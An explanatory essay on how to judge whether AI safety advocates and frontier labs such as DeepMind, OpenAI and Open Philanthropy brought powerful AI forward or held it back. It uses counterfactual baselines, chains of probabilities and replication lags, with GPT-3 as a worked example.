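# Did They Speed AI Up or Slow It Down? Judging the Net Effect of Individual Advocates and Labs

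## What does it mean to say that someone sped AI up or slowed it down?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Its early members mostly wanted people to understand how to control powerful AI before anyone built it. Critics, including some from the field, argue that these people instead made powerful AI arrive sooner, first by drawing attention to it and later by starting companies to build it. Defenders reply that the technology was coming anyway, or that the same people held it back in ways that are harder to see. Both sides are comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and they can disagree simply because they imagine different alternatives.

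### The movement and the labs

The early AI safety movement was a loose collection of writers, researchers and donors who feared that people might learn to build a machine far smarter than themselves before learning how to give it the right goals. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Ben Hoffman says they asked for work on aligning an AI's goals with human ones ahead of any rush to make AI more powerful.

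Three frontier labs, companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, come up repeatedly in the argument. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to develop general-purpose AI. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups, Google Brain, in 2023, according to Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind*. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from its backers. Its stated aim was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" (OpenAI, 2015). Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy there, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, as AI Business reported in *Eleven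 OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). How much the movement had to do with the founding of these labs is a separate historical question.

### Two dates, one of them invisible

"Speeding AI up" has no definite meaning until someone names a milestone, such as the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, or the first to do the whole job of a software engineer. Let T be the date at which AI reaches that milestone. The acceleration due to an actor is then

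A = T(without) − T(with)

where T(with) is the date in the world as it is and T(without) is the date in a comparison world, the baseline, in which the actor did not do the thing in question. If AI reaches the milestone in 2030 and would have reached it in 2032 without a certain lab, the lab accelerated AI by two years. If AI would have got there in 2029 without the lab, A is minus one, and the lab delayed AI by a year. One actor can push in both directions. A lab might publish a discovery that helps everybody and also hire people who would have made faster progress somewhere else. A is the net effect, what remains after adding the pushes together.

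The formula is a special case of a standard definition in statistics. Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) as the outcome if the unit gets the treatment minus the outcome if the same unit gets the alternative. The definition of A reverses the subtraction so that an earlier date gives a positive number. Holland calls it the fundamental problem of causal inference that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit; for example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on the old one.

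Holland describes two ways round the problem. The statistical one gives the treatment to some units and the alternative to others, and estimates an average effect over the whole population. The one he calls scientific relies on the assumption that a unit behaves the same way from one occasion to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes they have seen both outcomes because they assume the room has not changed in between. Both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can test, and the history of AI fits both poorly. There is only one such history, so there is no population to average over, and no one can return to 2015 and rerun it without OpenAI. Smaller pieces of that history, such as individual discoveries or rival models, are more numerous, and comparing them can inform a guess at T(without), but nobody can observe it.

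Reaching a milestone earlier than forecast does not by itself show how much a lab sped AI up. Google DeepMind says in its account of its own history that people considered AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, a decade ahead of its time. Taken at face value, this means that the milestone came ten years earlier than observers expected, not that DeepMind accelerated computer Go by ten years. The observers may have overestimated how hard the problem was, in which case another group might have solved it soon afterwards. They also weren't necessarily predicting when it would be solved without DeepMind.

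For future milestones, neither date is observable yet, so A is the difference between two forecasts. A forecaster who is badly wrong about the future price of computer chips will probably be wrong by a similar amount in both worlds, and subtracting one forecast from the other removes most of that error. A forecaster can therefore have some idea of how far a lab moved a date while having very little idea of the date itself. Errors about how the two worlds differ, such as where people would have worked or what rivals would have done, do not cancel. It is also possible that AI would never have reached the milestone in the baseline world. T(without) then has no value, and it makes sense to report how much the actor changed the chance of reaching the milestone at all.

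### Choosing the baseline

A claim that someone sped AI up or slowed it down needs a specific alternative world for comparison, and removing the actor is not enough to specify one. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and a company has many possible alternatives. OpenAI's staff might vanish, the company might collapse and its people find jobs at Google or in universities, a competitor might absorb it whole, or it might keep the same people but change its mission. In online debate about OpenAI in 2020, one proposed baseline was a world where the company does not exist but its researchers still do. A separate question is the marginal effect of one more employee or one more million dollars, which may differ from the effect of the whole company.

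The size of a lab's effect can depend heavily on which alternative we compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, AI reaches a certain milestone at 2030.0. If a particular lab had never existed but its staff had worked elsewhere in the field, the date would have been 2030.1. If those people had never entered the field, it would have been 2030.8.

| Baseline (illustrative) | T(without) | T(with) | A |
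|---|---|---|---|
| No lab; staff work elsewhere in AI | 2030.1 | 2030.0 | 0.1 years, about five weeks |
| No lab; staff never enter AI | 2030.8 | 2030.0 | 0.8 years, nearly ten months |

The lab and its actions are the same in both rows. The gap between the rows, 0.7 years, is what the staff would have added to the field without the lab, and the remaining 0.1 years is what the lab added by bringing them together. Two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the lab "greatly" accelerated AI. If a rival would have hired the whole team and given it more computers, the baseline date might even have been 2029.9, which would mean that the lab delayed AI by five weeks.

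The right row to use as a baseline depends on the decision somebody faced. A donor deciding in 2015 whether to fund a new lab should probably have used something like the first row, since the researchers were already working on AI and would have continued. The second row suits someone deciding whether to persuade gifted physicists to take up AI. Much of the dispute about real labs is about how readily others would have done the same work, which is an empirical question.

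David Lewis, whose theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), analysed causes in terms of what would have happened otherwise. He held that one should normally keep the past as it was until just before the event, make the smallest change that removes the event, and let things run forward from there. A baseline without OpenAI should therefore include the earlier success of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on data. OpenAI's founders explained in their announcement that deep learning had started to give outstanding results after decades of exploration, and this success encouraged both the company and its competitors. If we instead assumed that deep learning must have been doing badly for the founders not to start the company, we would conclude that progress would have been much slower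 without OpenAI, and we would be crediting the company with its own causes.

An estimate of what would have happened without a person or lab has to include how others would have reacted. Suppose OpenAI's founders acted only because DeepMind existed. A world without DeepMind would then lack OpenAI too, so DeepMind's total effect on the date of an AI milestone would include OpenAI's effect. Removing DeepMind but keeping OpenAI measures a narrower, direct effect. Both measures are legitimate, but they can differ in sign as well as size. Adding DeepMind's total effect to OpenAI's would count some of the same months twice.

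### Contribution, date, speed and value

Once we have chosen a milestone and a baseline, we can separate four claims that people often conflate: that an actor contributed to AI progress, that it changed the date of the milestone, that it changed the speed of progress at a particular time, and that it made the outcome better or worse. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Contribution is the easiest to document. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large round of funding, it listed its team's earlier research. That research included GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and work on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing power. These people plainly contributed to modern AI, but how far they moved any date is a separate question. A well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall, which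 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, shows why. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's passes through the same spot a moment later. Suzy fully caused the breakage, but if she had stayed at home, Billy would have broken the bottle almost as soon, so her A is a fraction of a second.

Conversely, an actor can move a date without contributing anything to the event. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December keeps a forest from catching fire in January, and it burns in February instead. Hardly anyone would call the rain a cause of the fire, though it did cause the delay. Yet if lightning in May burns a forest that lightning in June would have burned anyway, people readily say that the May strike caused the fire, although it too only changed the timing. The same asymmetry can distort talk about AI. A history of who "caused"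 modern AI will readily include a lab that released a model three months early and leave out a campaigner who delayed another model by three months. The formula for A counts both changes in timing, with opposite signs.

A change of speed can last or fade. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes an advancement, which shifts the whole future course of events earlier by a fixed amount, from a speed-up, which compresses it by a constant factor. Ord draws the distinction for curves that plot how well humanity is doing over time, but it also applies to a curve of AI ability. After an advancement of one month, every later milestone comes one month early. After a permanent speed-up of 1 per cent, a milestone that lay 10.1 years away arrives in ten years, and one that lay 101 years away arrives in a hundred. A speed-up by a factor γ brings forward a milestone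 D years away by D(1 − 1/γ) years, so more distant milestones move forward by more.

Ord doubts that permanent speed-ups are common, because a possible speed-up will often happen sooner or later whoever acts. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Bringing such a change forward produces only an advancement. In a hypothetical case, a lab finds a method that makes the whole field 20 per cent faster, and somebody else would otherwise have found it two years later. For those two years, the lab has a large and visible effect on the field's speed. After that, the field moves at the same pace as it would have without the lab, but with a fixed lead of four months. An observer who measured the pace of research during the two years and projected the 20 per cent gain forward for decades would greatly overstate the lab's effect. A lead can also shrink if the early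 burst provokes a later slowdown.

None of this settles whether an earlier date is good. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord shows that even in a simplified case, where all kinds of progress move forward together by one year, the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose life is generally improving. If the end comes from outside, on a date that progress does not affect, such as the burning out of the sun, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final, presumably higher one. If progress itself brings the end, for instance through a technology that destroys its makers soon after they discover it, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in exchange. Ord takes no position on which case is the real one, and says explicitly that he is not arguing against progress.

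Labs do not advance everything evenly, and Ord allows that speeding up some kinds of progress more than others could do good where speeding up everything equally would do harm. A lab might make the world safer if it brought powerful AI forward by a month and the methods for controlling it forward by a year. A campaign that slowed AI down by delaying only the most careful developers might make the world more dangerous. Someone who cares much more about who builds powerful AI than about whether it arrives in 2030 or 2031 can accept that OpenAI moved the date forward and still approve of its founding.

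## Did people who warned about AI help to start the leading labs?

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything the human mind can. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that such AI would probably kill everyone. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, according to TIME (2023). People who think the safety movement brought about what it feared quote Altman's remark more often than any other.

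### Altman's claim and Yudkowsky's view

Altman gave three reasons, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find money when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile.

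It is hard to tell how much Altman was teasing. The newsletter described the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had criticised Altman and his peers in December. Yet Altman posted a friendly selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes in the same month as the tweet. He can speak first-hand about the decision to start OpenAI, but he played no part in DeepMind's first funding. He also ran a company that Yudkowsky accused of endangering everyone, so it suited him to give Yudkowsky some of the responsibility.

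Altman's three reasons describe what Yudkowsky contributed, but not how much sooner anything happened because of it. Altman didn't name a milestone, estimate when it would have been reached without Yudkowsky, or estimate how much other people sped it up, including the researchers who invented the techniques. He would have needed to do all of this to rank Yudkowsky above "anyone else".

Yudkowsky agrees that the founding of the labs mattered, and thinks it was a disaster. In a 2021 Twitter thread, he wrote that OpenAI had a "huge negative impact", and that everything else the people who launched it did with their lives was a rounding error by comparison. He thought the launch had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people developing AI. He has also acknowledged his own part in DeepMind's funding. A commenter on the essay *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* notes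 that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, gives the same account of the introduction as Altman's tweet. Altman and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about Yudkowsky's contribution, but neither has said how much later AGI would arrive if he had done something else with his life.

### From Yudkowsky to DeepMind

The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, as the New Statesman (2025) reported. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Keach Hagey's Altman biography, *The Optimist*, describes Thiel as a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky therefore knew one of the few rich investors who already took superhuman AI seriously.

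Two of DeepMind's founders, Legg and Hassabis, met Thiel in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute. DT Next says that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with "a role" in the introduction. These accounts may all go back to the same few people's recollections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

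According to the commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, Legg wrote comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was then publishing, and had received a monetary prize from the institute. The commenter doubts that these ties amount to influence. Legg had popularised the term AGI himself, and he and Yudkowsky may simply have come from the same small group of enthusiasts.

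If that is right, the size of Yudkowsky's effect depends on which of his actions we imagine removing. If he had only failed to make the introduction to Thiel, Legg would still have been at a conference run by an institute that Thiel funded, and might well have met him anyway. If Yudkowsky had never founded the institute, there would have been no such conference, and DeepMind's founders would have had to find their first backer some other way. Imagining the institute away gives Yudkowsky a larger effect, but it also removes everything else the institute did.

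It is unclear how much Thiel's money mattered. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, so Thiel was not the only willing investor. But Tallinn had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays, and would have been less likely to invest without them. Investors also tend to find a company more attractive once somebody well known has put money in.

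Investors of this kind were probably scarce in 2010. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman later said, according to Fortune (2025), and he recalled that pursuing it could ruin a career. If that was true in 2014, a start-up that openly aimed at AGI four years earlier must have had few potential investors. But Google, one of the world's largest companies, bought DeepMind after only four years, which suggests that the founders might have found serious money by about then even without Thiel. This is only weak evidence, because Thiel's investment had helped to build the company Google bought.

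### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

The movement influenced OpenAI partly through *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control and might destroy humanity. Some of his ideas came from Yudkowsky or overlapped with Yudkowsky's. For example, Bostrom made famous the thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paper clips, which Yudkowsky regards as a misunderstanding of his own idea. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Both he and Altman read it, and both met Bostrom in 2015. Altman also wrote about AGI on his blog that year.

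The emails in which Musk and Altman planned OpenAI became public because Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's founding mission. OpenAI published some of the emails in its defence in 2024, and more came out in the court case. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not", so he wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, and thought it could attract many of the fifty best people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

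A month later Altman sent a plan. A group of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI, a foundation would own the technology, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk agreed with the June plan and had doubts only about the legal structure.

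Concern about danger was clearly part of the motive, since someone without it would hardly begin by asking whether the technology could be stopped. But the prospect that a particular company would build it first pushed the founders to act. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes emails in which Musk's colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that he also feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

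The private emails are better evidence of motive than the launch announcement, which was meant to attract recruits. Three days before it appeared, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." When a correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI research away could increase the danger, Sutskever replied that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it also helped recruitment.

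The 2015 emails in the compilation don't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom by name. This counts only slightly against Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The founders also talked by phone and in person, and many of the published emails were chosen by lawyers arguing about money and control, who had no reason to look for Yudkowsky. Still, the emails support a different explanation much more strongly, that the founders started OpenAI because they feared DeepMind. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started, that may have contributed more to OpenAI's founding than his ideas did.

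### Would Google have had a rival anyway?

In his first email, Altman assumed that somebody would build AGI whether or not he did. On that assumption, a new lab changes who builds it and perhaps how, but has little effect on when. The founders made this assumption, but their emails can't show that it was correct.

Some of the same emails support this view. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying the researchers OpenAI wanted. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year. Another candidate was earning $800,000 there, and a third received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team to kill the project. Without OpenAI, most of these people would have kept doing AI research, with more pay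 and more computers.

How far OpenAI brought AGI forward may depend on how much computing power matters. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips on which researchers train AI models, and estimated that the research group Google Brain had around 100,000. He thought that, given enough hardware, somebody would find the right algorithms. If so, the date of AGI depends mainly on how fast hardware improves and how much of it people buy, and a lab with 600 processors can't have moved it far unless it persuaded others to spend more. But in February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". On that view, gathering the best researchers in one place could bring AGI forward substantially. Sutskever was one of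 the best-informed people in the field, and his emphasis shifted a long way in seventeen months, so outsiders have reason not to treat either view as settled.

There is also evidence that OpenAI was hard to replace. Facebook and Google Brain had excellent researchers, but employing them is different from setting out to build AGI. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy looked for organisations that explicitly aimed at AI powerful enough to transform society, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, with the start-up Vicarious as a possible third. With so few candidates seven years after DeepMind's founding, we can't assume that another would have appeared when OpenAI did. OpenAI's own launch was also precarious, as Musk was still asking on the day of the announcement whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes".

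A successful lab can also discourage the rivals that would otherwise have replaced it. In an October 2022 email that came out in the lawsuit, Altman told OpenAI's board that one move would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison 2026). The email doesn't prove that anyone was deterred, but OpenAI's presence may have kept some other AGI start-ups from forming, so their absence isn't proof that nobody else would have tried.

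The trial resolved none of this. In May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A verdict on the merits would have concerned what the founders promised one another, and would not have required the court to consider what the AI industry would have looked like without them.

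### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The most direct payment from the safety movement to a frontier lab came after the lab was founded. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly fund, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms set out in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation received no equity, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, would oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

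Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It did not discuss in its published reasons whether the grant might make transformative AI arrive sooner. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, so the same small network is also connected to the next frontier lab.

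Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI looked modest at the time beside the $1 billion that the founders had announced. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, which he concluded was endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it signaled to everyone in the movement that OpenAI was a good place to work on safety.

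Figures that OpenAI published later make Open Philanthropy's $30 million look more important. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everybody else, according to Fortune (2024), so the $30 million was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million total. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that expanding from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors would cost no more than $18 million over the next year. Open Philanthropy's annual payment would have covered more than half of that.

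Even so, the grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, which had happened fifteen months earlier. Without the grant, OpenAI would most plausibly have looked for other money sooner. Altman had already asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years in February 2016, according to Tech Emails, a website that publishes correspondence from court cases. The original backers might have honoured more of their pledges, or OpenAI might have set up its profit-making arm before 2019, in which case the grant could have delayed commercial investment. But research at the edge of a field is unpredictable, and with less money OpenAI could have afforded fewer failed experiments before it had to impress investors, so it might have raised less, or raised it later. The endorsement could have mattered more than either effect on funding, if it led talented people to join OpenAI who would otherwise have done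 something unrelated to building AI.

### Multiplying the links

Each step in this history is plausible, and a story made of plausible steps tends to sound plausible as a whole. The arithmetic is less kind. Take the path from Yudkowsky through Thiel to DeepMind, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the introduction was decisive, in the sense that without it DeepMind would not have got comparable funding at the time. If so, suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the lack of funding would have kept DeepMind from becoming a leading lab. And if that happened too, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that nobody else would have filled the gap. If all three links were decisive, AI reaches some milestone twelve months later in the world without Yudkowsky's introduction. If any of them was not, it arrives on the same date as in the real world. The expected acceleration is

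0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 12 months = 0.1 × 12 months = 1.2 months.

On these odds, there is a 10 per cent chance that the introduction changed the date by a year and a 90 per cent chance that it made no difference. Somebody who accepts all of them should therefore credit Yudkowsky with about five weeks on average, though somebody who finds the whole chain convincing might credit him with the full year.

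The multiplication works only if we estimate each link's chance of being decisive on the assumption that the earlier links were decisive. People usually judge the links separately, which goes wrong when the same fact bears on all of them. Suppose we think it equally likely that money for AGI was scarce in the early 2010s and that many investors would have funded it if asked. Scarcity would make every link more likely to have been decisive.

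| Illustrative case | Introduction decisive | Funding decisive | Nobody fills the gap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money scarce | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.448 |
| Money plentiful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.226 |

The separate chances still average 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, but the chance that all three links were decisive rises from 0.1 to 0.226, and the expected acceleration is 2.7 months. Dependence can also lower that chance, if the circumstances that make one link decisive keep another from being decisive. The three separate chances alone are consistent with an expected acceleration of anywhere from zero to 4.8 months.

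Yudkowsky may have influenced OpenAI in two ways, through Bostrom's book and through DeepMind. If either influence would have been enough to make Musk and Altman act, removing only one would have changed nothing, but removing both might have changed a great deal. Removing an influence might also have sped AI up. If Hassabis and Legg had failed to find a backer and gone to work at Google in 2011, they might have made faster progress with Google's computers than they did in a small start-up. In that case, the introduction to their backer would have delayed AI.

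### Crediting the movement with the safety field

Defenders of the movement reply that anyone who blames it for DeepMind and OpenAI because they grew out of its ideas should also credit it with the field of AI safety. Without the movement, they argue, companies would have built powerful AI anyway, a little later, with hardly anyone studying how to control it. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* argues roughly that market forces will produce AGI sooner or later, and that the question is whether one would rather have had the warning, even if it sped things up.

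A critic who holds Yudkowsky responsible for every lab with some connection to him can't fairly insist on strict proof before crediting him with a single safety researcher. A comparison with a world without the movement should leave out both the labs it encouraged and the researchers it inspired, except for those that would have appeared anyway.

But the reply concerns whether the movement did good. If the movement brought AGI forward by a year and also created most of the field that works on controlling AGI, the overall result may have been good, but AGI would still come a year sooner. The safety field's work counts toward the change in timing only to the extent that it sped AI up or slowed it down, for instance if its methods made AI products more useful or its warnings made a company wait.

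Another commenter on the same essay compares Yudkowsky with Albert Einstein, saying that nobody sensible blames Einstein's 1905 publication of special relativity for Hiroshima. The commenter argues that even Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons should be judged against alternative histories, such as one with no centralised military project, in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller fail to stop Enrico Fermi from publishing his results on graphite reactors. This is a better argument for Yudkowsky's defenders than the appeal to credit, because it addresses timing. If publication had helped other countries towards a bomb, a letter that helped to start one weapons programme might have slowed down another.

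## Would the same work have been done anyway?

Szilard wanted Fermi to keep his graphite results secret because he expected German physicists to be working on the same problem. People who think individuals matter little to the date of AGI argue more generally that once the ingredients of a discovery are available, several groups are usually close to making it, so removing any one of them would delay the discovery by only weeks or months. Replaceability is how much of the same work others would have done, and how soon. If OpenAI was highly replaceable, it hardly changed the date of AGI, however much it contributed.

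### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) describes how they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Ogburn and Thomas asked. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

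The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in 1961. He found 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, and observed that people had repeatedly noticed the phenomenon since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton (1963) later named lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them. He hypothesized "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He saw discoveries made by only one person as exceptions that needed a special explanation.

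Merton drew some of his best evidence from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without having seen his work, but sometimes only after a long delay. Cavendish found in 1781 that an electric current is proportional to the voltage driving it, and Georg Ohm published the same law 46 years later, in 1827. If others would have done an AI lab's work only after a delay that long, the lab could have moved the arrival of AGI by decades.

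The lists can also make independent discoveries look more alike than they were. Ogburn and Thomas recorded five claimants to the steamboat, among them the Marquis de Jouffroy, who drove a boat up the Saône by steam in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who opened a regular service on the Hudson in 1807. Both men built steamboats, but Fulton's came 24 years later and after a great deal more engineering. If we define a discovery more loosely, more people count as having made it. Similarly, many groups have built "a large language model", but far fewer have built one that can do a particular job well.

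A list of multiple discoveries also doesn't give a rate. 148 cases in nearly five centuries are too many for the phenomenon to be very rare, but they could be most of the important inventions or a small fraction of them. A defender of Merton can reply that many discoveries are credited to one person only because publication stopped everyone else from finishing. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any discovery made by one person can then be counted as a multiple that publication cut short.

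### Turning a lag into an acceleration

The replication lag is the time between a first result and the first comparable result from another group. It is easier to measure than whether the result was inevitable. If a second lab matches a model seven months after the first lab publishes it, a natural guess is that the first lab brought that ability forward by seven months.

The guess is right only if the second lab worked independently and announced its result as soon as it had one. Otherwise we need two corrections. Let L be the lag between the two announcements, h the time that the leader's example or methods saved the follower, and s the time for which the follower had already had the result before announcing it. If the leader announced its own result at once, then

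A = L + h − s

With a lag of seven months, the leader's acceleration was eleven months if the follower published promptly but would have needed four more months without the leader's help. If the follower had no help and held back its result for five months, the acceleration was two months. If the formula gives a negative number, the follower had the result first, so the leader did not change the date of the first discovery and A is zero.

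Anyone can look up L, but finding s takes inside knowledge, and h is itself a counterfactual. The follower must also be the fastest of all possible replacements, since T(without) is the earliest date anyone would have reached the milestone.

### How GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most thorough attempt to measure these quantities for a language model. It focuses on GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study in 2022, writing case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models and talking or exchanging emails with about thirty experts. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original, was trained from scratch and scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests.

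The first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which was finished in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately was Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months. The seven-month figure depends on which events one compares, because DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, and Cottier's best guess was that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019.

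| Comparison between GPT-3 and Gopher | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to completion | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Completion to completion | October 2019 | December 2020 | 14 months |
| Publication to publication | May 2020 | December 2021 | 19 months |

The relevant lag is 14 months for when such a model first existed and 19 months for when the world could read about one. The seven-month figure mixes the two, but it does show how soon after the announcement a rival had caught up.

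Cottier thought that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3. They lacked the insight that such models would be so useful, and that making them bigger would improve them so predictably, until they got it from OpenAI. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work on large language models by six months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of one to 18 months. Without that help, adding six months to the seven-month lag, DeepMind would have had its model thirteen months after GPT-3's publication.

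A second estimate gives a shorter delay. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken six months (again with an interval of one to 18) for anyone else to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it. The number is lower partly because either discovery, by any lab, would count. But the two estimates are only loosely consistent, and the interval is wide enough that OpenAI could have mattered hardly at all or a great deal.

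Cottier also estimated how much earlier than expected GPT-3 arrived. Extrapolating the average growth in computing power used for training suggested that it came 25 months early, but this fell to two months after allowing for the biggest models always being ahead of the average. A researcher at a safety lab guessed about a year. Cottier's weighted average was eleven months. This measures how far ahead of expectations OpenAI was, not necessarily how far ahead of its rivals. He warned that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor and that he was generalising from a few cases in one field.

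The slower copy was also much cheaper. Cottier estimated the total computing cost of GPT-3, including failed experiments, at $49 million, and that of OPT-175B at $6 million. Part of the saving came from newer chips, and some of the rest came from tools and insights that others had published by then. So a lab that looks hard to replace when it makes a discovery becomes easier to replace each year, even if nobody studies what it did.

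### The lag in 2026

In 2026 the most closely watched followers are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright.

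Other comparisons give somewhat longer lags. In October 2026 open models were six to seven months behind in cyber security, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

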